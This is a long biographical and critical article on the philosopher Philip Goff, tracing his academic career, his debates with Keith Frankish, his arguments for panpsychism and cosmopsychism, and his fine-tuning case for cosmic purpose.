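# Philip Goff: career, main works and comments on AI consciousness

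## Education, university posts and public work

Philip Goff (born 1978) is a British philosopher at Durham University who defends panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of the physical world. People outside philosophy mostly know him from podcasts and two books for general readers, *Galileo's Error* (2019) and *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023). His interview with the journalist Gareth Cook was one of *Scientific American*'s most viewed articles of 2020.

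Goff uses the word "consciousness" to mean subjective experience of any kind, such as seeing red or feeling pain. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that public audiences often take it to mean something more sophisticated, such as awareness of one's own existence (*The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*). In Goff's sense, a sheep in pain is conscious even if it never thinks about itself.

### From Leeds to Reading

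Goff grew up near Liverpool. In an interview for Polymath World Channel's *Philosophy of Mind*, he remembers leafing through something by Lenin in a second-hand bookshop and finding the claim that people are purely matter. He wondered where feelings come in if we are just mechanisms. Lenin's claim is a version of physicalism, also called materialism, which holds that everything, including consciousness, is physical and that physical science can in principle explain it. Its traditional rival is dualism, the view that consciousness is separate from the physical body and brain.

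Goff started university in 1997. By his own account, he planned to become a rock star and went mainly to put off getting a job. As a philosophy undergraduate at Leeds, he thought physicalism and dualism were the only two options. Dualism reminded him of his Catholic upbringing, and he became a committed materialist. But by the end of the degree neither view made sense to him, and he wrote his dissertation on the claim that we can't solve the problem of consciousness.

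Goff's own arguments had left him stuck, and he gave up philosophy for a time. At 21 he was in Poland, teaching English and learning Polish as single-mindedly as he had studied philosophy, which he now hardly thought about. "Panpsychism", a 1970s article by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, drew him back. It combines four claims, each of which looks reasonable alone: living things consist entirely of matter; their mental states don't follow from the physical properties of that matter; those mental states are nevertheless real properties of the organism; and a complex thing has no properties that don't come from its parts and the way they fit together. Anyone who accepts all four has to conclude that the parts of a brain have some further property, beyond the ones physics describes, from which minds arise. Since almost any matter could end up in a brain, the conclusion applies to matter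 in general. Goff remembers Nagel as "almost a bit embarrassed" by it.

Panpsychists hold that the missing property is consciousness. Goff usually introduces the idea by pointing out that a sheep's experience is simpler than a human's, and a snail's is simpler than a sheep's. The panpsychist continues this series down to electrons and quarks, or whatever physicists finally decide the basic constituents are, and holds that these too have extremely simple experience. The view doesn't require every object to have a mind of its own, because a collection of conscious particles need not itself be conscious. Goff once used a picture of socks on a lecture slide to make this point to undergraduates, and one of them posted a photo of it on social media as an example of what Durham was teaching.

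In his early twenties, Goff saw panpsychism as a middle way that avoided the problems of both views he had learned at Leeds. He says that when he looked for someone to study it with, the only university he found in the country with a panpsychist philosopher was Reading, where Galen Strawson taught. He took a master's degree there and then a doctorate.

Goff's conversion to panpsychism was less straightforward than it sounds on the podcast. For several years after he encountered the view, he criticised it in print, so he knew its weak spot before he began defending it. The first journal article in the publication list on Durham University's *Professor Philip Goff* is "Experiences Don't Sum" (2006), a reply to Strawson. It pressed the combination problem, the difficulty of explaining how many tiny conscious things could make up one human mind. "Why Panpsychism Doesn't Help Explain Consciousness"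 followed in 2009. In 2011 he published a chapter called "There Is No Combination Problem", and in 2024 he returned to the question of the 2009 paper in "How Exactly Does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?".

### University posts

After leaving Reading, Goff did postdoctoral work at the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University, according to the biography in Center for Process Studies' *Philip Goff*. By 2010 he was a research fellow at the University of Hertfordshire, on a publicly funded project called "Phenomenal Qualities" (the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks). He held that post when *Metaphysics*, a student reference book he wrote with Beebee and Effingham, was published. Philosophie.ch's *Philip Goff* dates the book to 2010. Goff has also worked at King's College London and at the University of Birmingham, where both of his co-authors taught.

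Goff was a lecturer at the University of Liverpool, probably straight after Hertfordshire, though short biographies tend to leave this out. His staff page there, *Dr Philip Goff MA, PhD*, lists a grant from the Australian National University for a project called "Arguing against physicalism", which ran from February to August 2012. He may therefore have done some of his Australian research during his Liverpool years rather than just after his doctorate. He taught the first-year metaphysics course and shared the later courses in metaphysics and philosophy of mind with Barry Dainton. He gave his research interests as "attacking physicalism and defending panpsychism", which he has continued to do since, and complained that his fellow metaphysicians didn't think enough about consciousness.

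He then moved to Budapest as an associate professor at Central European University, which he calls "a unique and wonderful institution" in his author note for Interalia Magazine's *Philip Goff*. He was probably there in March 2016, when he debated Wittgenstein's private language argument with Hanoch Ben-Yami, a philosopher at the university. The argument is supposed to show that nobody could have concepts for purely private mental items. Goff admits on his website that if it works, his entire approach to consciousness is confused.

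Goff moved to Durham University in about 2018. The university's *Spotlight on*, a profile with university rankings from 2024, places his arrival six years earlier, and the university's repository added one of his older essays, *There is more than one thing* (2011), on 30 October 2018. He was an assistant professor in 2019, when the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed him for Mindscape's *Philip Goff on Consciousness Everywhere*, and still one in June 2020, when he was the guest on LSE's *Out of the Vat 7* (2020). He was an associate professor in 2023 and a full professor by December 2024. He now helps to run the department's undergraduate teaching. He writes on his staff profile that he is not 60, whatever Google says.

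### Articles, broadcasts and debates

Goff has published about fifty academic papers and has written for newspapers and magazines including the *Guardian*, *Aeon*, *Scientific American*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Times Literary Supplement*. One of his *Aeon* pieces is headlined "Panpsychism is crazy, but it's also most probably true." He has kept a blog, *Conscience and Consciousness*, which presents academic philosophy to a general audience, and he writes a newsletter on Substack.

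Broadcasting takes up more of his public life than print does. *Complete Archive*, his own "very rough and ready" list of his recorded interviews, talks and debates, suggests when he reached a wider public. It has six entries for 2018, fifteen for 2019 and about thirty for 2020. *Galileo's Error* came out in November 2019, so the increase follows that book rather than his 2017 academic book on the same subject. His biggest podcast appearances came later, with Joe Rogan on 24 November 2021, Lex Fridman on 3 February 2022 and Tim Ferriss in 2025. On BBC radio he has taken part in an edition of *In Our Time* on panpsychism and has argued with Daniel Dennett, the best-known philosophical opponent of views like his. In December 2024 he debated God and atheism with Rowan Williams, the former archbishop of Canterbury, and two others before a sold-out audience at the Royal Institution in London,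 according to Durham University's *Beyond God and Atheism debate* (2024).

Goff told Ferriss that psychedelic drugs partly explain why panpsychism has become popular despite sounding odd. Many people come away from a psychedelic experience with a sense that consciousness pervades the universe, then find that a professional philosopher defends something similar on other grounds. Goff added that he himself came to the view for "cold-blooded, intellectual reasons", not through psychedelics.

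The novelist Philip Pullman, whose *His Dark Materials* features conscious particles called Dust, discussed panpsychism with Goff in 2019 in Literary Hub's *Philip Goff and Philip Pullman Talk Materialism, Panpsychism, and Philosophical Zombies*. Pullman compared panpsychism to Copernicus's theory. Astronomers before Copernicus had kept adding loops to the planets' orbits to save the idea that everything circled the earth, and Pullman thought current explanations of consciousness had reached the same state. He felt that panpsychism removed such complications, and said "it was like the sun coming out". He was praising the theory's elegance, which Goff also tends to stress. Elegance doesn't settle whether the theory explains anything, a question Goff worried about in his early papers.

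Much of Goff's broadcasting consists of debates with opponents, often the same ones repeatedly. In 2020 he debated Bernardo Kastrup, an idealist who holds that reality is entirely mental, three times. David Papineau, a physicalist at King's College London, has been an opponent since before 2011. He and Goff filmed an early exchange for the website Philosophy TV, wrote a journal article together in 2014 and recorded a three-part podcast debate in 2017. Goff says that their views are polar opposites and that each man developed his in discussion with the other.

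Goff also takes part in political debate as a sideline. He argues that taxation isn't theft because people don't own their pre-tax income, and he has defended this view on BBC Radio 4's *The Moral Maze* and, in April 2024, against the philosopher Michael Huemer.

### Mind Chat and Keith Frankish

Goff also argues regularly with Keith Frankish, a philosopher with an honorary post at the University of Sheffield. The two are close friends, and since 2021 they have hosted an online show, *Mind Chat*, where they question scientists and philosophers about consciousness. The show's joke is that Goff thinks consciousness is everywhere and Frankish thinks it doesn't exist.

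Frankish's position is called illusionism. In *Mind Chat's Philip Goff and Keith Frankish On Why We Are Conscious* (Maden, 2021), he explains it with an apple. Most philosophers work with a picture in which a person who sees a red apple is sensitive to the apple's redness and also aware of a private, mental redness. Frankish thinks there is no mental redness, only the apple and the complicated reactions it sets off in the brain. In his view, the impression of something extra is a trick the brain uses to keep track of how things are affecting us.

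Illusionists answer the common objection that an illusion of pain would hurt just as much as pain by specifying what kind of illusion they mean. A summary on Frankish's page at PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, sets out a "distortion thesis", according to which we misrepresent our own brain processes when we look inward, in a way that strongly inclines us to *judge* that they have special felt qualities. On this account, the illusion is a false belief that is very hard to shake off, not a second feeling that would itself need explaining.

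Goff has sometimes put the view of his friend Frankish more bluntly than Frankish does. In the conversation with Pullman, he said that Frankish believes, "in some sense", that no one has ever felt pain. Pullman had just pointed out that illusionists don't deny that people feel pain, and the chairman, Nigel Warburton, observed that the qualification "in some sense" was important. Frankish's own words support them. He told Maden, "We know when we're in pain, of course", and added that we don't necessarily know what pain is.

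Goff and Frankish disagree mainly about what you learn by attending to a pain or a colour. Goff holds that you learn something about its nature, and that no theory could have a firmer starting point. Frankish holds that you learn only that something is going on, and are misled about what it is. He grants that if the felt essence of pain were real, the case for panpsychism would be "quite strong", so he accepts much of Goff's reasoning but rejects its first step.

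Guests face two hosts with opposing views of consciousness. The first guest, Tim O'Connor, was a dualist, so the conversation included three rival theories. A later episode on free will, with the geneticist Kevin Mitchell, illustrates the format. After some banter, Mitchell explains his view for about ten minutes, and the three of them discuss the philosophical background. Frankish starts probing around the half-hour mark, and twenty minutes later the hosts are disagreeing about what Mitchell's position amounts to. Audience questions begin about an hour and a half in. Some guests get much longer. Carroll, who thinks the known laws of physics need no additions to account for consciousness, debated the subject on the show for six hours.

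Episodes of Mind Chat have appeared irregularly. As of March 2026, the newest in its audio feed was a conversation with the philosopher Andy Clark about his book *The Experience Machine*, dated 10 December 2024. Two others were posted a minute apart the evening before, so these appear to be upload dates, and the conversations may be older.

### The standing of panpsychism among philosophers

Goff often says that he has watched panpsychism become respectable. He told Ferriss that fifteen years earlier, philosophers in his tradition ridiculed it if they thought about it at all, and that it is now a mainstream academic position that lecturers teach to undergraduates and journals regularly publish. Durham University's profile of Goff similarly describes a "fringe, almost mocked, idea" that he helped turn into a serious school of thought, but Durham employs him, so the profile is not independent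 support for his account.

Goff's publication list is somewhat better evidence that panpsychism is not a fringe view, because it shows what other editors were willing to commission. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* published an entry on panpsychism by him in 2017, and Routledge published a handbook on the subject in 2020. In 2021 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted an issue to responses to his work by philosophers and by scientists such as Carlo Rovelli, Christof Koch and Anil Seth. *Religious Studies* ran a special issue on panpsychism and ideas of God in 2026.

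The account of panpsychism's standing before Goff's fifteen years needs more qualification. Strawson's defence of the view drew a journal issue's worth of replies in 2006, including one by Goff, and a collection subtitled *Panpsychism in the New Millennium* had appeared by 2009. Some philosophers were taking panpsychism seriously enough to argue with it well before those fifteen years began, and much of the credit belongs to Strawson.

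Philosophers discuss panpsychism, but few hold it. Goff told Polymath World Channel that materialism is "still just about the most popular view". The best independent check is the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers for their views on many questions. On consciousness, about 7.5 per cent accepted or leaned towards panpsychism. About a third chose functionalism, on which a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system's workings, and a little over a fifth chose dualism. Eliminativism, the option closest to Frankish's illusionism, drew about 4.5 per cent. The first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, didn't offer panpsychism as an option, so the two surveys can't show how fast support has grown.

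## The case for panpsychism in the books of 2017 and 2019

### The papers against panpsychism

Goff began his career by raising a problem for panpsychism that he has since spent much of his career trying to solve. Strawson had argued that experience could not arise from matter that has none, because nothing about such matter would explain why experience appeared. He called this unexplained appearance "brute emergence" and thought it impossible, so he concluded that the smallest pieces of matter must already have experience. In *Experiences Don't Sum*, Goff (2006) replied that Strawson's own view also required brute emergence. If a brain consists of a billion particles and each feels a slight pain, then there are a billion subjects, or things that have experience. Nothing about them explains why there should be one more subject, the person whose brain it is.

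This is the combination problem, which Goff took from the American psychologist William James. James imagined packing a hundred feelings together as tightly as possible. Each would remain "shut in its own skin", and if a hundred-and-first feeling belonging to the whole group appeared, nobody could have deduced it from the other hundred.

Goff also argued that combination was contradictory, at least when the combined experience differs from the experiences that make it up. Suppose ten particles, each in slight pain, make up one thing in severe pain. If the small pains are parts of the big one, then what each particle feels is part of what the whole thing feels. But feeling slight pain is not part of feeling severe pain. By the same reasoning, a person made of conscious particles would feel what a billion particles feel, all at once, instead of seeing people, cars and buildings.

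A panpsychist might say that the particles do combine but that we can't understand how. Goff thought Strawson couldn't give this answer, because Strawson rejected physicalism on the premise that introspection shows us what our experience is in itself. If it does, it should also show us that our experience consists of billions of smaller ones, and it doesn't. Eleven years later Goff based his own case on the same premise, so he faced the same difficulty.

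His second paper used one of the panpsychists' favourite arguments against them. The conceivability argument, best known from David Chalmers, concerns zombies, imaginary creatures physically identical to us but without experience. If zombies are conceivable, meaning that no amount of reasoning would uncover a contradiction in the idea, then they are possible. If they are possible, the physical facts don't guarantee consciousness, and physicalism is false. Dennett denies that zombies are conceivable, while Papineau accepts that they are but denies that this makes them possible.

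Panpsychists who accept the argument hope to fill the gap by attributing experience to particles. In *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009), Goff imagined an "itchy twin", a physical duplicate of him in which every particle feels itchy but the whole feels nothing. If you stab it, it screams and runs away but feels no pain. This seems just as conceivable as an ordinary zombie. Goff then made the particles as favourable to panpsychism as he could. In his "fragmented twin", one particle feels cold, another feels tired, a third smells roast beef, and so on for every ingredient of his own experience. There is still no single subject that feels cold and tired while smelling roast beef.

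He explained these cases with a principle, No Summing of Subjects, according to which the existence of some subjects never logically guarantees the existence of another. Physical objects are different, because once all the parts of a table are in place, the table exists. The only exception he allowed was a particle that already had a complete human experience, and he thought that possibility too strange to take seriously.

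Panpsychists can get round the principle by adding, for example, a special relation that bonds experiences together, or extra laws of nature under which conscious particles give rise to conscious brains. Goff replied to each proposal that anyone can make the same addition without believing in conscious particles, and that the resulting theory is simpler. A dualist, for instance, can use extra laws to link consciousness to ordinary brain matter. *Combination for Panpsychists*, a reply to the 2009 paper, traces the argument to Goff's understanding of combination and proposes giving up some of the assumptions behind it.

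### Consciousness and Fundamental Reality

By 2017 Goff had switched to defending panpsychism. Goff (2023), in *Science vs. Scientism in Consciousness Research*, calls *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality* perhaps the most detailed version of his case. According to a 2019 review, *Philip Goff, Consciousness and Fundamental Reality*, the first five of the book's ten chapters deal with physicalism and the other five with his alternative.

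Unusually for an opponent of physicalism, Goff finds big problems with the best-known arguments against it, including the one about zombies. The trouble is that some concepts don't reveal what they refer to. People had the concept of water for thousands of years without knowing that water is H2O, and they could conceive of water without hydrogen, although there can be no such thing. Many physicalists say the same about pain. In their view our concept of pain picks out a state of the brain without telling us what that state is, so zombies can be conceivable and still impossible. To block this reply, Goff needs a reason to think that pain is unlike water. His argument runs roughly as follows:

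1. When you attend to a pain, you learn what it is to be in pain. It is to feel a certain way.
2. If physicalism is true, being in pain is at bottom a physical matter, such as certain cells firing, or some state doing a particular job in the brain.
3. You learn nothing of that sort by attending to a pain.
4. So physicalism is false.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, which philosophers call revelation. In *Can Science Explain Consciousness?*, Goff says that the mystery is why consciousness exists, because we know nothing better than our own feelings. In comments under a 2026 post in his newsletter, he calls it self-evident that how a pain feels defines it, just as having three sides defines a triangle. He sees two possible replies for the physicalist, that our concept of pain is really about what pain does or that the concept doesn't reveal what pain is, and finds both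 "extremely implausible". He accepts that others may not find his starting point self-evident, but says that philosophers can only begin from what seems most evident to them. Frankish, for example, has a different starting point. The argument is therefore only as strong as a premise for which Goff has little further support to offer.

The book's positive view is Russellian monism. As Daniel Stoljar explains in his review, *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality*, Russellian monists agree with dualists, against physicalism, that ordinary physical properties don't account for consciousness. Physicists define mass and charge by what they do, mass by gravitational attraction and resistance to acceleration, and charge by attraction and repulsion. Russellian monists hold that mass and charge must also have an inner nature and, unlike dualists, that this nature accounts for consciousness.

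In Goff's panpsychist version, the inner nature is consciousness. He thinks an electron's mass is a very simple form of experience, which physicists describe by its effects, rather than a property the electron has in addition to experience. This is supposed to avoid the trouble with physicalism, because the explanation of consciousness draws on more than physicists describe, and the trouble with dualism, because consciousness isn't a separate thing that must somehow move matter.

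Some philosophers reply that there is nothing more to mass than what it does. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* (2024), Goff cites an argument against this view that goes back to Russell. If every property is just what it does to other things, and those things are in turn just what they do, the definitions are circular. Goff doesn't insist on this argument. He says that even if the rival view is coherent, his own is coherent too, and we can choose it for what it explains.

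Russellian monism also helps with one of his complaints from 2009. He had then treated the experience of particles as an addition to their physical properties, and had objected to this addition. If mass is itself a form of experience, nothing has been added. This doesn't answer his other complaint, because a billion conscious particles are still a billion subjects, whatever the nature of their mass.

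### From conscious particles to a conscious universe

The last part of the book therefore turns to cosmopsychism. According to Metapsychology's review of *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality*, Goff holds that "there are no deflationary analyses of subjecthood." A party does have a deflationary analysis, because once people are drinking and dancing together, there is no further fact about whether a party is going on. Goff thinks a person's consciousness, by contrast, can't consist only of particles being conscious. In *Cosmopsychism, micropsychism and the grounding relation*, Goff (2020) argues that the particle version of panpsychism needs a deflationary account of human and animal experience, and that the cosmic version doesn't.

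Cosmopsychists explain human minds by starting from the universe as a whole rather than from smaller minds. Goff adopts Jonathan Schaffer's view that the universe is the one fundamental thing and that everything else depends on it. He adds that the universe is conscious and that human minds are aspects of its consciousness. One of his models is colour. A colour is more fundamental than its hue, saturation and lightness, which are aspects of it rather than parts that combine to make it. Goff calls this relation "grounding by subsumption". If our minds stand in this relation to the universe, they depend on it without being assembled from smaller minds.

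Saint-Germier, in *Consciousness all over the place*, points out how far the book travels, from the obvious fact that we are conscious to the highly non-obvious claim that the cosmos is. A reader can accept the argument against physicalism and get off long before the end. Goff himself makes the destination sound less grand than it might. The conscious universe need not think or plan, and in the 2024 paper he describes its experience as "meaningless". (He has defended a purposeful universe elsewhere, on other grounds.)

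Cosmopsychism faces the combination problem in reverse, which Miri Albahari named the de-combination problem. We can conceive of a conscious universe in which no person or animal is conscious, so the consciousness of the universe doesn't seem to guarantee ours. A conscious universe provides only one subject, but there are billions of human subjects. Goff admits that so far the cosmopsychist has only "pushed the lump to another part of the carpet".

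In his 2024 solution, hybrid cosmopsychism, a basic law of nature brings a new subject, such as a person, into being under certain physical conditions. The subject then takes over some experience that previously belonged to the universe, and gives it back at death or whenever the subject stops being conscious. Goff illustrates the transfer with a witch who gets headaches and passes each one to a passer-by, who feels the witch's own headache rather than a similar one.

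A second law selects what the new subject receives. At the level of particles, a brain is far more complicated than anything we notice in experience, so each person gets a thinned-out version of what the universe experiences in that region. Goff compares this to taking a view of a lake with trees and birds and removing everything but the lake. In *Putting Consciousness First*, his 2021 reply to the critics of *Galileo's Error*, he writes that this mismatch between brains and experience was his main reason for returning to cosmopsychism. He doesn't think conscious particles could solve this problem, even if they passed their experiences on to a person. If the brain states behind your hunger, your itch and your image of red lay in a circle, you wouldn't experience them as arranged in a circle.

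No new properties appear when a new subject does, so matter behaves just as it did before. And since a law guarantees that the subject appears, nobody can conceive of the universe and its laws without also conceiving of us. So the theory does what Goff designed it to do. But in 2009 he had rejected extra laws as a solution, on the ground that anyone who accepts them might as well be a dualist. He now answers that a dualist's laws connect two fundamentally different kinds of property, whereas his world has only one kind. That does make his theory simpler, but it is much less clear whether this outweighs the complexity added by a conscious universe, transferable experiences and a law of thinning. Goff offers no way of measuring simplicity that would settle the question.

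### Galileo's Error

Goff simplified a good deal for *Galileo's Error*, which begins with history. In 1623 Galileo distinguished the size, shape, location, motion and number of material things from qualities such as white, red, bitter and sweet, which he placed in the creature that perceives them. On Goff's reading, this made mathematical physics possible. Nobody could write an equation for a taste, so Galileo moved tastes out of matter and into the soul, leaving physicists with a world they could describe entirely in numbers. In *A Post-Galilean Paradigm*, published by Edge, Goff adds that Galileo was completely clear about this and meant physical science only as a partial description of reality.

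Goff tells this story to answer a common argument for physicalism, that physical science has explained so much that it will surely explain consciousness too. If he is right, physical science has succeeded partly because Galileo excluded the qualities of experience from its scope, so its success elsewhere is no reason to expect it to explain them.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch objected in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that Goff was reading his own ideas into Galileo. Goff replied that he had learned this interpretation from historians of science, and quoted one of them, Filip Buyse. As a fallback, he argued that whatever Galileo believed, physicists have ignored the qualities of experience, and their success at other things tells us little about how they would do with these qualities. I think this is the better argument, although it means the history in the book's title only illustrates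 his case.

Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, argued for patience, because life once seemed to need a special ingredient too, and biologists gradually explained it without one. He also thought that Goff demanded too much of an explanation, and objected that nobody can test panpsychism. Goff answered that all the facts about living things can be publicly observed, whereas each of us knows about experience only from our own case. He accepted that nobody can test panpsychism but denied that this favours physicalism, which he said is no easier to test. Experiments show which brain states go with which experiences, and the rival theories all accept those results.

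Goff needs further arguments to show that physical science can't explain consciousness. He uses the conceivability argument, described above, and the philosopher Frank Jackson's knowledge argument. In Jackson's example, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows everything that physical science can teach about colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it's like to see red. She already knew all the physical facts, so there must be more to seeing red than those facts. Goff often replaces Mary with a neuroscientist who is colour-blind, or blind from birth. He thinks that reading about the brain won't give her the experience, and also that the experience contains information that no physical description can convey, so a physical theory can't explain it.

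The philosopher Walter Veit debated this with Goff in February 2026. Veit had published an essay in reply to Goff, who responded in the comments on 18 February, and the two argued for five days. Veit published the exchange on 2 December as *My Debate With Philip Goff* (Veit, 2026), remarking that it had produced no real winner.

Goff began by saying that he doesn't think introspection is infallible, or that we know from the inside what consciousness is in every creature. He then asked whether a neuroscientist blind from birth could ever know what it's like to see red. Veit replied that if science never reveals the inner nature of anything, it doesn't really explain non-conscious things either, and that if it sometimes does reveal the nature of things, Goff has lost his reason for treating consciousness as an exception. Goff said that this didn't answer his question. Veit then argued that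 a blind neuroscientist would learn something about colour experience, just as people who study bats have a better idea than most of us of what it's like to be a bat. Goff agreed that she could learn a lot about the structure of colour experience, but asked again whether she would know the quality of red.

Veit's bats show that this kind of knowledge comes in degrees, which is easy to forget when the only question is whether Mary learns something, but not that anyone could get all of it from a textbook. Goff's reply to Seth suggests that he could accept the first half of the dilemma. All our evidence about water concerns what it does, so an account of what it does explains all of that evidence. He thinks we have further evidence about pain, because we feel it. The dispute therefore depends again on revelation, which Veit has no reason to grant.

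Neither argument rules out dualism. Goff's main philosophical objection to dualism is that it is needlessly complicated, because it posits two basic kinds of property where panpsychism posits one. He also raises the question of whether a non-physical mind would leave traces in the brain. The complexity objection is much weaker than his objection to physicalism, which he thinks can't be true. In *Putting Consciousness First* he says that he would certainly embrace dualism before physicalism.

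The simpler theory comes from Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote about it in the 1920s. In Eddington's version, which is easier to follow, physics does not tell us what matter is in itself. The only thing we know about its nature is that the matter in our own brains has experience, and the simplest guess is that the rest of matter is of the same general kind. In *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (2018), a post on his blog Conscience and Consciousness, Goff compares what the two men did for consciousness with what Darwin did for life, and says that "the job has already been done." That claim is hard to reconcile with the combination problem, which he was still working on six years later.

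Carroll objected that if a physical property causes an experience, which then causes some behaviour, we might as well say that the physical property causes the behaviour and leave the experience out. Goff replied that charge is a form of consciousness, not a cause of one, so whatever charge does, consciousness does. He compared doing physics to "playing chess when you don't know what the pieces are made of." Carroll also pointed out that an electron's charge never changes, whereas our experience changes constantly. Goff saw nothing incoherent in a very simple mind whose experience always stays the same. These replies show that panpsychism is consistent with physics, but they give Carroll no reason to believe it unless he already accepts that physicalism has failed.

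### Rocks, socks and cups of coffee

Goff claims that what a rock is made of is conscious, not that the rock itself is, and he made the same point with his lecture slide about socks. Cosmopsychism doesn't imply that the rock is conscious either, because a region of a conscious universe need not contain a subject of its own. Tallis, in *Galileo's Error by Philip Goff*, misreads Goff's definition of panpsychism as meaning that everything has consciousness.

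*Panpsychism an interview and a critique* (2020), a hostile post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, calls Goff "a slippery arguer" who changes his position from article to article. Goff has changed his account of how human minds arise more than once, but the point about rocks holds in every version described here.

Goff thinks it is partly a scientific question which large things are conscious. In the 2024 paper he tries out an answer from integrated information theory, which says that a system is conscious to the degree that the whole holds more information than its parts do separately. The theory places consciousness at whichever level has the most of this integrated information. If the molecules in a cup of coffee have more of it than the whole cup does, the cup isn't conscious. If a person's cerebral cortex has more than any single neuron in it, and more than any larger thing it belongs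 to, the cortex is conscious. Goff had to alter the theory slightly because the original doesn't allow one conscious thing to be part of another, and his view requires both the universe and the people in it to be conscious.

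## Why? The Purpose of the Universe and the turn to religion

In *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), Goff argues that the universe is directed towards life. This gives a goal to the conscious universe of his 2017 book, which didn't need to think or plan. He argues that you can believe in this purpose without believing in the "Omni-God", his name for the all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good God of traditional religion.

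Goff came to the idea through teaching. In *Purposeful universe*, his summary of the book for *Aeon*, he says that the philosophy department at Durham asked him to teach philosophy of religion when he arrived. He taught the arguments against God from suffering and found them as convincing as ever. Then he taught the arguments for God and was surprised to find them convincing too, especially the one from fine-tuning. He lost a lot of sleep over this until, a few weeks later, while watching ducks in a nature reserve, he realised that the two arguments don't conflict. Suffering is evidence against the Omni-God, but fine-tuning supports only the claim that the universe is in some way directed towards life, possibly without a designer. According to Five Books, he still feels "silly" defending cosmic purpose because it doesn't fit with his peer group.

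### Fine-tuning as a comparison of probabilities

Fine-tuning is the finding that some constants of physics lie in the narrow range that allows life. Physicists have to measure these constants, because their theories don't predict them. One example in Lewis, Barnes and Goff's *Cosmological fine-tuning* (2025) is the Higgs vacuum expectation value, which sets the typical mass of fundamental particles. If it were too large, protons and neutrons wouldn't stick together, so hydrogen would be the only element. If it were too small, protons would capture electrons and turn into neutrons, so there would be no atoms. The values that allow significant complexity occupy less than one part in 10¹⁶ of the range the theory permits.

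Goff uses Bayes' theorem, on which evidence supports whichever hypothesis made it more probable. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that before looking at the constants you give cosmic purpose a probability of 1 in 1,000. You think life-permitting constants have a chance of 1 in 10 if there is a purpose, and 1 in 1,000,000 if there isn't. The probability of purpose, once you learn that the constants permit life, is

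(0.001 × 0.1) ÷ (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.99.

A long shot has become 99 per cent likely. But changing any one of the three numbers can reverse the result, as these equally invented cases show:

| Purpose, before the evidence | Life-permitting constants, given purpose | Life-permitting constants, given chance | Purpose, after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
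| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1% |

Goff puts the odds of getting the right constants by chance at less than 1 in 10¹³⁶. Odds that small would outweigh almost any initial scepticism, so the argument depends mostly on whether the figure is meaningful. A narrow part of a range has a small probability only if all the values in the range are about equally likely. If the range is infinite, any finite part of it has a probability of zero, however wide. In *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?* (2024), Goff mentions but doesn't defend a solution by the philosopher Robin Collins, who counts only the values for which we can tell whether life would be possible.

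The probability of life in a purposeful universe is also open to dispute. Goff thinks such a universe would plausibly aim at life because life has objective value. He uses the example of a lottery in which Jo Bloggs and the lottery boss's partner are equally unlikely to win, but people suspect foul play only when the partner wins. Goff thinks life-permitting constants are like the partner because they would be special even if they hadn't come up. Someone who doesn't believe in objective value has less reason to consider them special.

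A common reply is that we shouldn't be surprised by fine-tuning, because we wouldn't exist without it. Goff answers with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. Five expert marksmen fire at you from close range for over an hour and always miss. If they had hit you, you wouldn't be around to wonder about it, but you would still want to know why they missed. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, reviews recent criticisms and also concludes that an explanation is needed. Many physicists disagree. The most popular answer in the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), chosen by 26 per cent, was that the constants are brute facts that need no further explanation, while 9 per cent chose an intelligent designer.

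Goff sometimes makes the evidence sound more dramatic than it is. He writes that if the cosmological constant, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, were "a bit bigger", no two particles would ever have met. According to Lewis and colleagues, stars and life might still arise with ten or even a hundred times as much dark energy. Such an increase is much larger than "a bit" suggests, though it is tiny compared with the value physicists expected from quantum theory, which is about 10¹²⁰ times the observed one.

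### The multiverse and the inverse gambler's fallacy

About 20 per cent of the physicists in the survey chose the multiverse. If there are enough universes with different constants, some will probably allow life, and we could only find ourselves in one of those. Goff long thought this was the best explanation. In 2017 he had suggested that a conscious universe might have fine-tuned itself, but he then came to prefer the multiverse, until discussions with probability theorists changed his mind again.

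They convinced him that the inference commits the inverse gambler's fallacy, a charge that Ian Hacking made in 1987 and Roger White developed in 2000. You walk into a casino, see someone on an extraordinary winning streak, and conclude that the casino must be full. A full casino makes it more likely that *somebody* wins big, but not that *this* person does, and this person's win is what you saw. Similarly, suppose a universe can have any of *n* equally likely settings and only one allows life. The probability that our universe has the right setting is 1/*n*, however many others there are. White says we must use our most specific evidence, that this universe allows life, and other universes don't help explain that.

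Critics say that the casino analogy leaves out a selection effect, because we couldn't have observed a universe without life. P. J. McGrath imagined a woman called Jane who is asleep while an unknown number of people each roll a pair of dice. Someone will wake her only if a player rolls a double six. When she wakes, she can reasonably infer that there were many players. White replied that any double six would have woken Jane, but a life-permitting universe wouldn't necessarily have contained us.

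Goff changes the example so that Jane, like us, doesn't exist before the dice are rolled. She learns that her IVF doctor, during a breakdown, rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg and needed a double six. If the roll had failed, she wouldn't have existed to discover it. But it would be silly for her to conclude that many other doctors had been rolling dice over other eggs, because their rolls would have made no difference to her doctor's. She could reasonably infer that her own doctor had rolled many times, but this would correspond to our universe having many attempts at its constants, which multiverse theorists don't propose.

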